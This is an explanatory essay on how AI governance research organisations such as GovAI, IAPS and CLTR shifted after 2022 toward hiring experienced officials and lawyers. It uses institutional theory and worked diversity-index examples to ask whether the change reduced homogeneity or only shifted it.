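# The professionalization of hiring in AI governance research after 2022

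## The field before 2022 and what changed

AI governance research is the study of which laws, institutions, standards and policies should guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers working on this risk ask, for example, whether governments should license the developers of the most capable models, or whether a state that controls the supply of specialised chips can influence who can train them. They write papers, brief officials, respond to public consultations and sometimes spend months on loan to a ministry. Many work in think tanks and small non-profits that depend on philanthropic grants.

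Until about 2022, these groups drew mostly on young researchers from a few universities and from effective altruism, a movement described below. They then began to recruit lawyers, civil servants, national-security officials and people from industry. Professionalization here means this shift from hiring committed newcomers to hiring people with established careers and credentials. It may have made the field less homogeneous, or it may have replaced one kind of sameness with another, and these outcomes are easy to confuse.

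### Who did the work by 2022

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, was an early source of the field's people and money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace its name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and its moral outlook to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare. EA also took much from the rationalists, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of an early institute on the risks of superintelligent machines.

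The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a project within GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has given more than $4 billion with the couple across all causes and that it began supporting AI safety in 2015. By 2023 its grants for work on AI risk had reached $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff.

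The early staff were young for a practical reason. The field had no curriculum, degree programmes or record of past success by which to judge applicants, so funders backed individuals and teams without the usual signals of credibility. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger similarly writes that the early grants went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres because the field was so small.

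The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the clearest case. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and GovAI counts a 2016 Yale research group and a 2017 Oxford programme as its predecessors. In 2021 it left the university and took the Centre for Effective Altruism as its fiscal sponsor, the charity through which it operated legally and financially. Ben Garfinkel, then acting director, wrote in GovAI's review of that year that many people had made large sacrifices to enter the field by retraining, moving across the world or giving up better-paid careers. Some early staff therefore had other careers behind them or in prospect, but an earlier career was something to give up, and nobody yet treated it as the qualification for the work. The researcher Lennart Heim arrived on a three-month fellowship with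 little experience and within two years was advising governments.

The smaller groups drew on people from varied backgrounds. The Legal Priorities Project, since renamed the Institute for Law and AI, brought lawyers into the field, though mostly as academics; one of its founders, Jonas Schuett, was still finishing a doctorate in law in 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, had an AI governance team that later became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, had government experience among its founders. But its first two hires beyond them, announced in early 2022, were a Cambridge researcher on AI policy and a former executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden.

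Open Philanthropy (2019) granted Georgetown University in Washington $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) under Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. CSET grew to more than 50 full-time staff, with over $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. GovAI, by comparison, had 25 people as late as May 2024. The largest organisation in the early field was therefore the one that least fit the usual description of it. Matheny's background reveals little about the rest of the staff, and CSET studies the security effects of new technology in general, of which catastrophic risk is only a part. Still, experienced officials were working in the field, with Open Philanthropy's funding, more than three years before the post-2022 period. After 2022, other organisations looked for such people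 on a larger scale.

### Why hiring changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and politicians' interest in AI rose sharply over the following year. Campos and Schiff describe a movement that had worked mainly on technical safety and then turned much of its effort to policy. They also describe a surge of demands on a small number of experts. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), written from inside the field, likewise states that policymakers had woken up "quite abruptly", that their institutions were struggling to hire or train experts, and that there were more vacancies in AI governance than ever before.

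The summits and safety institutes institutionalized this demand. Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which 28 countries attended, and set up the first national AI Safety Institute. The United States issued an executive order on AI that autumn, while the European Union was finalizing its AI Act. GovAI wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the responsible department. The new institutes also competed for staff, and some GovAI fellows joined the British one.

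Governments' demand for expertise is thus well documented, but there is less evidence that they wanted it from *experienced professionals*, meaning people with about five or more years in law, government, national security or industry. An organisation can also respond to a shortage of experts by training more beginners, as GovAI did when it expanded its seasonal fellowships for early-stage researchers and newcomers from 12 places in 2022 to 24 in 2023. A scheme to help mid- and late-career professionals change fields was then one of several possibilities under consideration. The shortage dated back to at least 2019, when Matheny complained at CSET's launch, in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, that "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply".

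GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a later and more specific demand. It announces an "Applied Track" for the 2026 summer fellowship, open to people with experience in communications, policy, advocacy, operations or fundraising in other fields. GovAI's stated reason is that the field increasingly needs staff who do something other than research. This is direct evidence of why hiring changed, but only for one organisation and certain posts.

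The collapse of FTX is a harder cause to assess. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's most prominent donors. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank, noted in its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) that FTX's philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk and that its fall drew press attention to the communities involved. GCRI's *December Newsletter* (2022) refers to "disruption and scrutiny". The claim that organisations then hired outsiders to distance themselves from EA is an inference.

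Three later developments support it less than they first seem to. In 2024 GovAI prepared to leave its fiscal sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures, citing a global presence and deeper relations with partners. In 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) attributes the change to the growing number of donors the organisation works with and to confusion with better-known organisations, and doesn't mention EA. The third was a debate within the movement. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, asked whether the two should become separate fields, and a commenter quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, in favour of a separate movement for AI safety. But MacAskill's stated worry was that AI would take over EA, to EA's detriment.

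None of this rules out the motive, which remains plausible but unproved. An organisation that wanted to distance itself from a scandal would have little reason to say so in its annual report. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because the two shocks fell in the same month and any hiring that followed one also followed the other.

Funding is the best-measured cause, but the figures for governance are the least exact. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Those sums cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they do not measure spending on governance research. There is no figure for governance alone, but Coefficient Giving expects its governance giving to keep growing in 2026, according to a notice reproduced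 by Granted AI, a grants database. Individual organizations' budgets provide limited further evidence. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 and $11.9 million in 2025, and it ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff.

Growth in funding made it affordable to hire professionals, but did not by itself favour them over newcomers. A lawyer or a senior official costs more to hire than a recent graduate and gives up more by moving. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to plan for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. However, funding grew fastest in 2025 and 2026, too late to explain anything that happened in 2023. The same money also paid for more beginners. GovAI took 81 seasonal fellows in 2025 by one count in its report, and 74 by another.

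### What would count as reduced, and what as shifted

Critics have long called the field homogeneous, but they have seldom meant the same thing. Campos and Schiff repeat the charge of a "near-monoculture", which Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made in 2023, and connect it with the rationalists' norms of thought and argument. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer, a news outlet that Coefficient Giving funds, describes a "small, homogeneous community". This refers to shared funders, shared houses, friendships and romances, mainly among technical researchers. Neither criticism is about gender or ethnicity, and hiring a former prosecutor, for example, would not obviously address either of them.

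It is better to distinguish three kinds of homogeneity. *Demographic homogeneity* is similarity in gender, ethnicity, age, nationality and class. *Occupational homogeneity* is similarity in education and earlier employers. *Ideological homogeneity* is similarity in moral outlook, party politics and beliefs about AI. Any one of these could fall while the others stayed the same. For example, hiring a former diplomat who has followed effective altruist writing for ten years adds to the variety of careers in an office but may not add to the variety of opinion.

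Take careers first, because the arithmetic is simplest there. A common measure of variety is the Blau index, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each group:

B = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here each p is one group's share of the staff. The index is zero when everyone belongs to the same group and rises as people spread more evenly over more groups. Suppose eight people in an office of ten came from research and two from government. The index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If some years later two come from research and eight from government, the index is again 0.32. Most of the staff now come from government instead of research, but the office is as homogeneous as before, and this is what "shifted" means. If hiring had stopped at five and five, the index would be 0.50, and occupational homogeneity would be "reduced".

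The example also shows two ways to misread a change in variety. An office moving from eight researchers and two officials to two researchers and eight officials must pass through five and five, so a count taken at that point will show a gain in variety that may not last. The score also depends on how people are grouped. Four researchers, two lawyers, two civil servants and two security officials score 0.72, but grouping the last six as "professionals" lowers the score to 0.48. Anyone who reports a large gain in variety should say how finely they divided the categories.

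A reduction in demographic homogeneity would mean that the largest groups make up a smaller share of staff and that ages spread over a wider range. A change in the typical employee's age from 26 to 45 would be a shift if the range of ages stayed narrow, as would replacing graduates of one set of elite universities with graduates of another. Homogeneity could also increase. One commenter on Barnes's post guessed that EA's turn towards AI would bring in more men with scientific and technical degrees, which could happen even if the field recruited from a wide range of careers.

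Ideological homogeneity is the hardest to test because CVs do not record beliefs. It would have fallen if people in the field came to differ more about how likely catastrophe is, how soon it might come, what governments should do about it, and which party they vote for. It would have shifted if a new consensus replaced the old one, such as a shared concern with military competition between states in place of a shared utilitarianism. It might also not have changed, since employers who choose among experienced candidates partly by their views on AI risk could replace their entire staff without changing the range of opinion.

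The answer may also depend on the type of job. Research jobs involve finding and defending answers to open questions, which a doctoral student may do as well as a retired official. Contacts and a familiar background matter more in policy engagement, which involves getting findings to decision-makers, so professionals may well have arrived there sooner. GovAI's Applied Track suggests this, since it is for projects "in an area other than traditional research". But research was also open to professionals, and by May 2024 GovAI's research scholars included a former US diplomat and a former Treasury adviser.

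Leaders decide which questions to study and whom to hire next, and they can stay in place for years while new staff join below them. When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it set up an advisory board of five: Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Helen Toner of CSET. In May 2024, after the summit, the executive order and rapid staff growth, the board had the same five members. GovAI expected to revise the board later that year, and the new board was to become its formal board of directors once GovAI had fully separated from Effective Ventures.

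## What theory predicts when a field hires from established professions

Sociologists disagree about what happens when organisations begin to recruit from established professions. Some expect the organisations to become more alike, because their new staff share the same training. Others expect the newcomers to change the organisations they join. Most of the evidence comes from American colleges and Washington think tanks, so it suggests what to look for in AI governance but doesn't establish what happened there.

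### How professions make organisations alike

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, asked why organisations in the same line of work grow alike even while their managers are trying to change them. They argued that the pressure comes mainly from the state and the professions, and less from market competition than it once did. Powell taught at Yale's school of management at the time, and Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* connects the article's origin with students who changed into business dress for job interviews.

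DiMaggio and Powell described three processes of *isomorphism*, the tendency of organisations to take the same form. Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organisation conforms to the bodies it depends on, such as a government that writes its rules or a funder that attaches conditions to a grant. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when goals are vague and nobody is sure which methods work, so managers copy organisations that look successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, and it bears most directly on hiring.

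Universities and professional schools teach future lawyers or officials a common body of knowledge and a common idea of good work. Professional associations, journals and conferences then spread the same models among people who work for different employers. Employers narrow the range further when they recruit from a few schools or from one another, ask for the same qualifications and promote on the same criteria. The people they select tend to see the same problems and regard the same procedures as proper, so separate organisations make similar decisions without coordinating. Someone hired without the usual background learns the expected behaviour from colleagues.

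DiMaggio and Powell used "professionalization" differently, to mean an occupation's effort to control its own training and standards. AI governance has no licence or professional body, so its experienced hires bring standards already set by other occupations.

The theory also gives reasons to expect conformity in the field before the professionals came. DiMaggio and Powell expected more conformity where organisations depend on the same few funders and where goals are ambiguous, and AI governance before 2022 fits both descriptions. Effective altruism arguably also functioned somewhat like a profession, since it gave many early staff a common reading list, a network and a route to employment. On this view, the new hiring replaces one source of conformity with another, or adds a second.

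DiMaggio and Powell's claim concerns likeness between organisations, not among the people inside one. If one office employs only academics and another of equal size employs only lawyers, each scores zero on the Blau index. If they exchange half their staff, each scores 0.50, but the two offices are now identical, and their combined staff is still half academic and half legal. So every office in a field can become more varied while the offices grow more alike and the field as a whole does not change. Evidence about one think tank's staff therefore can't confirm or refute the theory.

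The predicted convergence does not always happen. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed convergence was more important than divergence, although their article's influence led to a one-sided picture of how institutions develop. In *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, Kraatz and Zajac (1996) tested the wider theory on 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States, using data from 1971 to 1986, and found surprisingly little support for it. Many colleges added vocational programmes, against the norms of liberal education, and the colleges became less alike. Student demand was changing quickly in those years, and demand for AI policy advice has changed at least as quickly since 2022, which is a reason to doubt that professional norms alone will determine what the field looks like.

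### Think tanks between four worlds

Think tanks are a special case because they draw on several professions at once. *Hybrid intellectuals* (Medvetz 2006), an early working paper, is based on the CVs of about a thousand experts at 22 major American think tanks, as well as archives and 45 interviews. Medvetz argues that think tanks sit between academia, politics, business and journalism, and depend on all four for money, staff and their idea of what an expert is. A policy expert has to produce credible research, know how legislation moves, sell ideas to donors and write for busy readers. These demands conflict, but think tank staff try to meet them all. According to UC San Diego's *New book out by Professor Medvetz* (2012), Medvetz's later book treats this unsettled position as the main source of think tanks' influence, because it frees them from the more clearly defined roles of the institutions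 around them.

The careers in Medvetz's data are correspondingly mixed. Of 876 experts, 57% had worked in at least two of the four worlds. The largest group, 23%, had worked in three or four of them, or in two that Medvetz regards as opposites, such as academia and business. Another 20% had combined academia and government, 16% had worked only in government, and 13% only in academia. The shares across Medvetz's ten career categories give a Blau index of 0.85, where the maximum for ten categories is 0.90.

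That variety did not extend to gender. Medvetz cites a 2001 count by two Washington Post reporters that found 279 men (about 68%) and 132 women among the experts at seven major think tanks. At least by these measures, a group can evidently be varied in occupation and still be demographically homogeneous.

Individual think tanks also differed far more than the overall figures suggest. At the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 53% of experts had worked only in government, while at the Brookings Institution the largest group, 37%, combined government with academia. People with purely academic careers were not the largest group at any of the think tanks. An AI governance institute that began in a university and then hired former officials would thus make its own staff more varied while becoming more like a typical Washington think tank.

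Medvetz's history also includes plain cases of imitation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a large book of recommendations for the incoming Reagan administration in 1980. By 1988 the incoming president had 36 such guides, most of them from think tanks. Short policy briefs spread in a similar way until almost every think tank produced them. Professional hiring may have helped, since a former congressional aide knows what a congressional office will read, but Medvetz doesn't separate its influence from simple copying.

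Medvetz's argument gives a reason to expect that officials will not displace everyone else in a field that hires them. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organisations, explains that efforts to gain one kind of resource, such as money, can weaken an organisation's hold on another, such as academic standing. The safest position is therefore usually somewhere in the middle. Brookings became better at dealing with the media when louder competitors appeared, while newer think tanks on the right hired people with doctorates and started scholarly journals. If AI governance groups behave similarly, those with many former officials should eventually want researchers again.

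In a short brief on his research, Medvetz (2012) concludes that think tanks tend to produce simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific work, because their experts must balance the search for truth against the wishes of sponsors, politicians and journalists. This need not hold for every think tank, but the pressures he describes could narrow the range of opinion in a field even as its members' careers diversify. A former diplomat, a lawyer and an economist who all write for the same funder and the same few officials may learn to leave out the same things.

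### What outsiders bring

The opposing prediction is that people from elsewhere bring knowledge and habits that an organisation lacks. The best evidence again comes from liberal arts colleges. Kraatz and Moore (2002), in *Executive migration and institutional change*, examined which American colleges adopted professional programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, when such programmes were controversial. Colleges were more likely to adopt them if their president had recently come from a college that already had them, or from one of lower status. Kraatz and Moore attribute this to the different skills, assumptions and values that leaders bring when they move.

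This finding is difficult to apply to AI governance for two reasons. The first is that college presidents run their institutions, whereas a former civil servant who joins a think tank as a senior fellow may have equally unfamiliar assumptions but no power to act on them. The finding therefore supports a prediction about outside directors and board members more than one about outside staff.

Second, a change within one organisation does not necessarily add variety to the field. The presidents in Kraatz and Moore's study brought in programmes that other colleges already had, so each receiving college changed but became more similar to the one its president had left. An AI governance group under a former defence official might likewise adopt the methods and priorities of a defence think tank. This would change the group, but whether it added variety to the field would depend on how many other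 groups had done the same.

Lee and Whitson (2025), in *Flowing with the Current and Making Waves*, offer a theory of why newcomers differ in their effect. They argue that people who move between institutions lose some of their sense of control, and recover it by applying what they learned in the old institution and absorbing the rules of the new one. The balance depends on the person and the institution. Lee and Whitson do not test their model, but it suggests asking how much an experienced hire had already adjusted before the job began. A diplomat long familiar with effective altruist writing, for example, may have done some of that adjusting already.

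Contacts are a separate benefit, and the evidence for them is weaker. One think tank director told Medvetz that moving an idea through Congress requires knowing who sits on which committee, who has seniority and which other groups might support the proposal. A former congressional aide arrives with much of that knowledge. The interview shows why a director would want to hire the aide, but it can't show that the hire widened the range of opinion in the office. Contacts could even narrow that range if a former official recommends former colleagues for the next vacancy.

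### Two calculations with invented numbers

How much hiring changes a field's make-up depends on the number of hires, the make-up of the profession they come from and how employers select them. Suppose, in an invented example, that a field employs 200 people, 25% of them women, and hires 100 more from a profession that is 45% women. If the hires are typical of their profession, the field now has 50 + 45 = 95 women among 300 people, or 31.7%. If employers select so that only 30% of the hires are women, the field has 50 + 30 = 80 women, or 26.7%.

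The general rule is short. Write *f* for the field's starting share of women, *h* for the share among the hires, and *w* for the hires' share of the enlarged field:

new share = f + w × (h − f)

Here *w* is one third, so a gap of 20 percentage points between the profession and the field raises the field's share of women by 6.7 points. If selection narrows the gap to 5 points, the share rises by only 1.7 points. Selection then removes three quarters of the possible gain, even though the profession is the same in both cases. Under the same rule, a mostly male profession can raise the share of women in a field that is even more male.

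Departures also affect the field's composition. If 100 existing staff, 25 of them women, left and the 100 hires replaced them, the field would end with 70 women among 200 people, or 35%. The same hires have a larger effect because fewer of the earlier staff remain. A field that grows quickly while keeping its early staff will change more slowly than its recent appointments suggest.

Careers are different because the group that grows can end up dominating. The next invented numbers are for a field that starts with mostly academic staff and keeps hiring from government.

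| Stage | Academia | EA groups | Government | Blau index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.46 |
| After some years | 35% | 20% | 45% | 0.635 |
| Later | 15% | 10% | 75% | 0.405 |

The index for the first row is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. In the second row it is nearly 0.667, the maximum for three groups. In the last row it falls below its starting value because government now dominates the field more than academia did. If the remaining staff split three to two between academia and EA groups, the index returns to its original level once about 70% of staff come from government.

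Both lines of research may be right about such a field, but at different times. The first officials hired are outsiders who bring unfamiliar habits, while later ones join colleagues who trained as they did, and DiMaggio and Powell's account then applies.

These sums assume that everyone has only one earlier career, but more than half of Medvetz's experts had at least two. Recording only a person's last employer would class a former professor who spent two years in a ministry as an official.

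### The make-up of the source professions

The effect on gender and ethnicity depends first on who works in the professions that the field recruits from. The most recent figures are for the British civil service, as of 31 March 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Civil Service statistics*, 2026). Women were 54.7% of all civil servants and 49.8% of the senior civil service, its top grades (Markson 2026, in *Civil Service Statistics*). Their share of the senior civil service was only about a third in 2008. Ethnic minorities were 19.2% of all civil servants, close to their 19.6% share of the economically active population, but only 10.6% of the senior civil service (Markson 2026, in *Civil Service Statistics 2026*).

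In 2025, 58.36% of American lawyers were men and 78.54% were white, according to American Bar Association figures reported in 2Civility's *US lawyer population grows for first time since 2020*. The figures come from a convenience sample, meaning the lawyers for whom data were easiest to obtain, so they are less precise than the decimal places suggest.

The makeup of the legal profession also varies widely by seniority and employer. The National Jurist's *Women in law hit new milestones as racial diversity growth slows* reports that in 2025 women were 52.09% of associates, the more junior lawyers in law firms, and 29.55% of partners. People of colour were 30.20% of associates, down for the first time since 2010, according to NALP, the professional association behind the law-firm survey. Women have been a majority of the lawyers in the federal executive branch since 2020, according to The National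 Jurist's *ABA report shows a rise of women in the law*.

The following table shows what happens when the invented field of 200 people again hires 100, from each of these professions in turn. The field still starts with 25% women, and its starting share of ethnic minorities is an invented 20%. The British and American definitions of an ethnic minority differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

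| Hires typical of | Women in the profession | Women in the field afterwards | Ethnic minorities in the profession | Ethnic minorities in the field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK civil service, all grades | 54.7% | 34.9% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| UK senior civil service | 49.8% | 33.3% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| US lawyers | about 42% | about 31% | about 21% | about 20% |
| US law-firm associates | 52.1% | 34.0% | 30.2% | 23.4% |

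Hiring from any of the four groups would raise the share of women in the invented field, but the effect on ethnicity varies. Senior British officials would bring the field closer to equal numbers of men and women but make it noticeably whiter, so a single hiring policy can reduce demographic homogeneity on one measure and increase it on another. Law-firm partners would leave the field at 26.5% women, almost exactly the result of the selective hiring in the first calculation. A gain that small doesn't by itself show that employers favoured men, because they may only have recruited at a level where men already predominated.

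These figures do not cover American foreign-policy and defence officials or technology workers, so the rule above cannot predict whether hiring them would raise or lower the share of women in the field. Hires typical of either group would raise it if the group had a higher share of women than the field, and lower it if the group had a lower share. The same applies to ethnicity. Nationality is easier to predict for security officials, because American security posts generally require citizenship. A field that recruits many of them will probably become more American, whatever happens to its gender and ethnic mix.

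Age may change more reliably than gender or ethnicity. According to Markson, the median British civil servant is 43. The field's early staff were mostly young, so hiring typical civil servants would at first widen the range of ages.

Seniority makes all these estimates less certain. An experienced professional could be a law-firm associate or a partner, and the share of women differs by more than 20 percentage points between those two groups. Senior ranks also reflect whom employers recruited and promoted decades ago, so they can be very different from the profession's current intake. Only some senior people are willing to leave, since a partner or senior official may give up a high salary or a pension to join a small non-profit. Employers then choose among those who apply, and their criteria can move the makeup of the people hired further from the profession's average.

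## Appointment records: who was hired, and into which posts

Announcements and staff pages are the most direct evidence of who joined the field after 2022. They give job titles, earlier employers and sometimes dates, enough to tell whether a former official came to run an organisation, brief politicians or write papers. But an organisation that hires a former Pentagon official usually announces it and describes her career at length, while a recent graduate may get one line on a staff list. The named appointments therefore probably overstate the share of new staff who were experienced professionals.

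### Former officials at IAPS

The clearest change of leadership was at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), formerly the AI governance team of Rethink Priorities, which hired Jenny Marron as director of policy and engagement in October 2024. Marron came to AI policy from foreign policy, having worked at the White House National Security Council and, from 2010 to 2019, at the State Department. Her teams there worked on violent conflict and on using data to monitor instability around the world, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron*.

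In 2025 IAPS made Marron its executive director. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* also reports that Peter Wildeford, a co-founder, became chief strategy officer and would continue to guide the institute's "long-term vision and strategic research priorities". IAPS promoted three other staff members as well. So an outsider took charge while a founder kept considerable influence over what the institute studies. This complicates any comparison with the colleges Kraatz and Moore studied, where presidents from elsewhere brought new programmes with them. IAPS resembles those colleges more than a think tank that only adds a former official to its staff does, but if IAPS's research changed after 2025, Wildeford could be as responsible as Marron.

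IAPS then recruited a second security official, Leigh Nolan, as policy director. Nolan had spent 14 years working on national security in the US government, at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, where her last post was deputy assistant secretary for defence continuity. In IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*, Marron praises Nolan's experience, judgement and "deep commitment to the IAPS mission". Marron and Nolan had both worked at the State Department and on the White House's security staff. This roughly fits DiMaggio and Powell's expectation that people in a profession choose colleagues trained in the same places. A simpler explanation is that a policy director deals with officials, and former officials are good at that.

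The institute's researchers have more varied careers. Several belong to its Frontier Security team, which studies the security risks of the most advanced AI systems. Brianna Rosen, the research director, worked at the White House and later led a programme on AI at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University. She has spent nearly two decades in government and academia, according to IAPS's profile *Brianna Rosen*. Her deputy director, Nick Yap, was a founding member of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online disinformation. He managed its growth from two staff to 50 over ten years, according to IAPS's profile *Nick Yap*. Yap had already run research at a Washington think tank, so he changed subject more than occupation. So did Matthew Mittelsteadt, a senior researcher who, according to IAPS's profile *Matthew Mittelsteadt*, came from the Mercatus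 Center and the Cato Institute, both of which favour free markets.

Some researchers below the rank of director also came from government. Theo Bearman led policy on AI regulation in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had earlier worked at the bank HSBC and the consultancy Accenture, according to IAPS's profile *Theo Bearman*. Christopher Covino advised the US government's cybersecurity agency and directed cybersecurity policy for the mayor of Los Angeles. According to IAPS's profile *Christopher Covino*, he first held the institute's policy fellowship and then worked for it as an adviser. IAPS had therefore seen his work before it made him a senior researcher.

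IAPS also continued to hire people by the older route. Joe O'Brien held fellowships at GovAI and Rethink Priorities before joining the Frontier Security team, according to IAPS's profile *Joe O’Brien*. Jan Wehner, who arrived more recently, was a doctoral student in information security. As a student he founded an AI safety group in Delft, then went through three of the field's training programmes, including a GovAI fellowship (IAPS's profile *Jan Wehner*). Other researchers fit neither description. Lawfare's profile *Jam Kraprayoon* gives his earlier employers as the Asian Productivity Organization and two American non-profits, while the Social Market Foundation's profile *Bill Anderson-Samways* describes a climate policy researcher from a Westminster think tank.

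Former officials took the institute's top post and its main policy post, and joined its research staff without displacing staff who had come from the fellowships. Some newcomers also left. Shaun Ee, who had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government and helped run a cyber programme at the Atlantic Council, expanded IAPS's policy work in the United States. Lawfare's profile *Shaun Ee* now describes him as a consultant, so a count of current IAPS staff would omit him.

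### GovAI and CLTR

Rebecca Hersman was a more senior official than either Marron or Nolan, but GovAI gave her a research post, and she is now a senior research scholar there. She previously ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction. DTRA (2022) announced her arrival that April, and she stayed until January 2025. She oversaw more than 2,200 people and programmes worth over $2.4 billion, according to GovAI's *Rebecca Hersman*. Earlier, she spent six years as a deputy assistant secretary of defence and directed a nuclear policy project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Her work on nuclear and biological weapons also dealt with catastrophic risk, so her change of subject was smaller than her title suggests.

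How much time Hersman spends at GovAI is harder to judge than her credentials, because she also works as a consultant and as an adjunct at RAND and at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which both advise the US government. *Our Team*, the staff page of the Institute for Security and Technology, lists her as a distinguished senior fellow, one of 28 outside advisers. Anyone who adds up the rosters of these organizations could therefore count the same former official four times.

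The date she left the Pentagon suggests that the hiring of former officials in 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect how many were available, not just demand for them. A new US administration took office in January 2025, and a change of administration puts many senior appointees out of work at once. This is an inference from timing, and it can't explain the hiring of Marron, who joined IAPS before the election.

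Richard Danzig, by contrast, is not a GovAI staff member but one of its 26 listed affiliates, most of whom have their main jobs elsewhere. MIT Seminar XXI's *Richard Danzig Session Overview* describes him as a former Secretary of the Navy who has since consulted for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and as a RAND trustee. ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* adds that he served under President Clinton and recently wrote a paper on AI and cybersecurity. His affiliation gives GovAI standing and perhaps contacts, but it is little evidence of who does the institute's daily work.

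GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 staff in November 2026. Judging by their titles, 27 hold research posts, and 15 of those are research scholars, the rank below research fellow. Hersman is the only senior research scholar. The page doesn't describe their earlier careers, so the 15 could include several more former officials, as the 2024 scholars did. Still, GovAI has announced nobody else of her rank, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, was already acting director in 2021.

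The other 33 show a different kind of professionalization. GovAI now employs a general counsel, a senior research editor, people who manage its offices and personnel, and six people whose titles refer to hiring or "talent". These jobs are ordinary in any organisation of that size, and they do not necessarily affect what the researchers think or write.

GovAI's board changed more than its leadership did. Of the five advisers who served from 2021, Dafoe, Cotra and Ord had left by November 2026, and only Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, remained on the four-member board of directors. The new members are Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge. The board lost a funder's employee and a philosopher and gained two more academics. GovAI does not describe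 any of the four as a former official, so if professionals were to change what the institute studies, they would have to do so from posts below the board.

CLTR, the British think tank on extreme risks, expected its founding team of two to grow to six by the summer of 2022. Its first head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, came from Cambridge but had already advised several government departments and the state's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. She is now a senior adviser, and Hamish Hobbs directs CLTR's AI policy work. Whittlestone's career shows that "academic" and "government" are loose labels in Britain, where a researcher can work close to ministers for years without becoming a civil servant. Bearman, the former civil servant among these cases, went to IAPS.

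People also move from AI governance research into government. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI and then worked for OpenAI, is chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI. If she returned to a think tank, a count by last employer would record her as an official from outside the field.

### A separate institute for officials

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit known for its work on catastrophic risk, set up the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) in Washington rather than mix security officials into its existing staff. FSI, which is unrelated to the IAPS team with a similar name, is meant to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. FSI's *The Team* describes it as an "independently governed affiliate" that CAIS funds. FSI's *Frequently asked questions*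 adds that it compares findings from AI companies that cannot legally share them with one another.

All four of the institute's senior staff came from outside the field. CAIS (2026) gives their careers:

- Isaac Harris, the executive director, served 23 years in the US Navy, commanded a destroyer and then advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology. He later worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and for Exiger, a private company.
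- Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, had nearly two decades in federal service and was for a time acting Secretary of Commerce.
- Aaron Frank, the director of research, is a computational social scientist who had worked at RAND.
- Susan Malandrino, who runs communications, had advised the president of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

In July, Frontier Security Institute added 14 fellows, most of them also from national security backgrounds. Its published list includes two former CIA analysts, three former RAND staff, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and another former destroyer captain. One fellow, Dennis Murphy, is a doctoral candidate. None of the biographies mentions an earlier job at an AI safety organisation. The fellows serve as advisers, and the institute expects most of them to keep their main jobs elsewhere, so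 they add much less capacity than 14 staff would.

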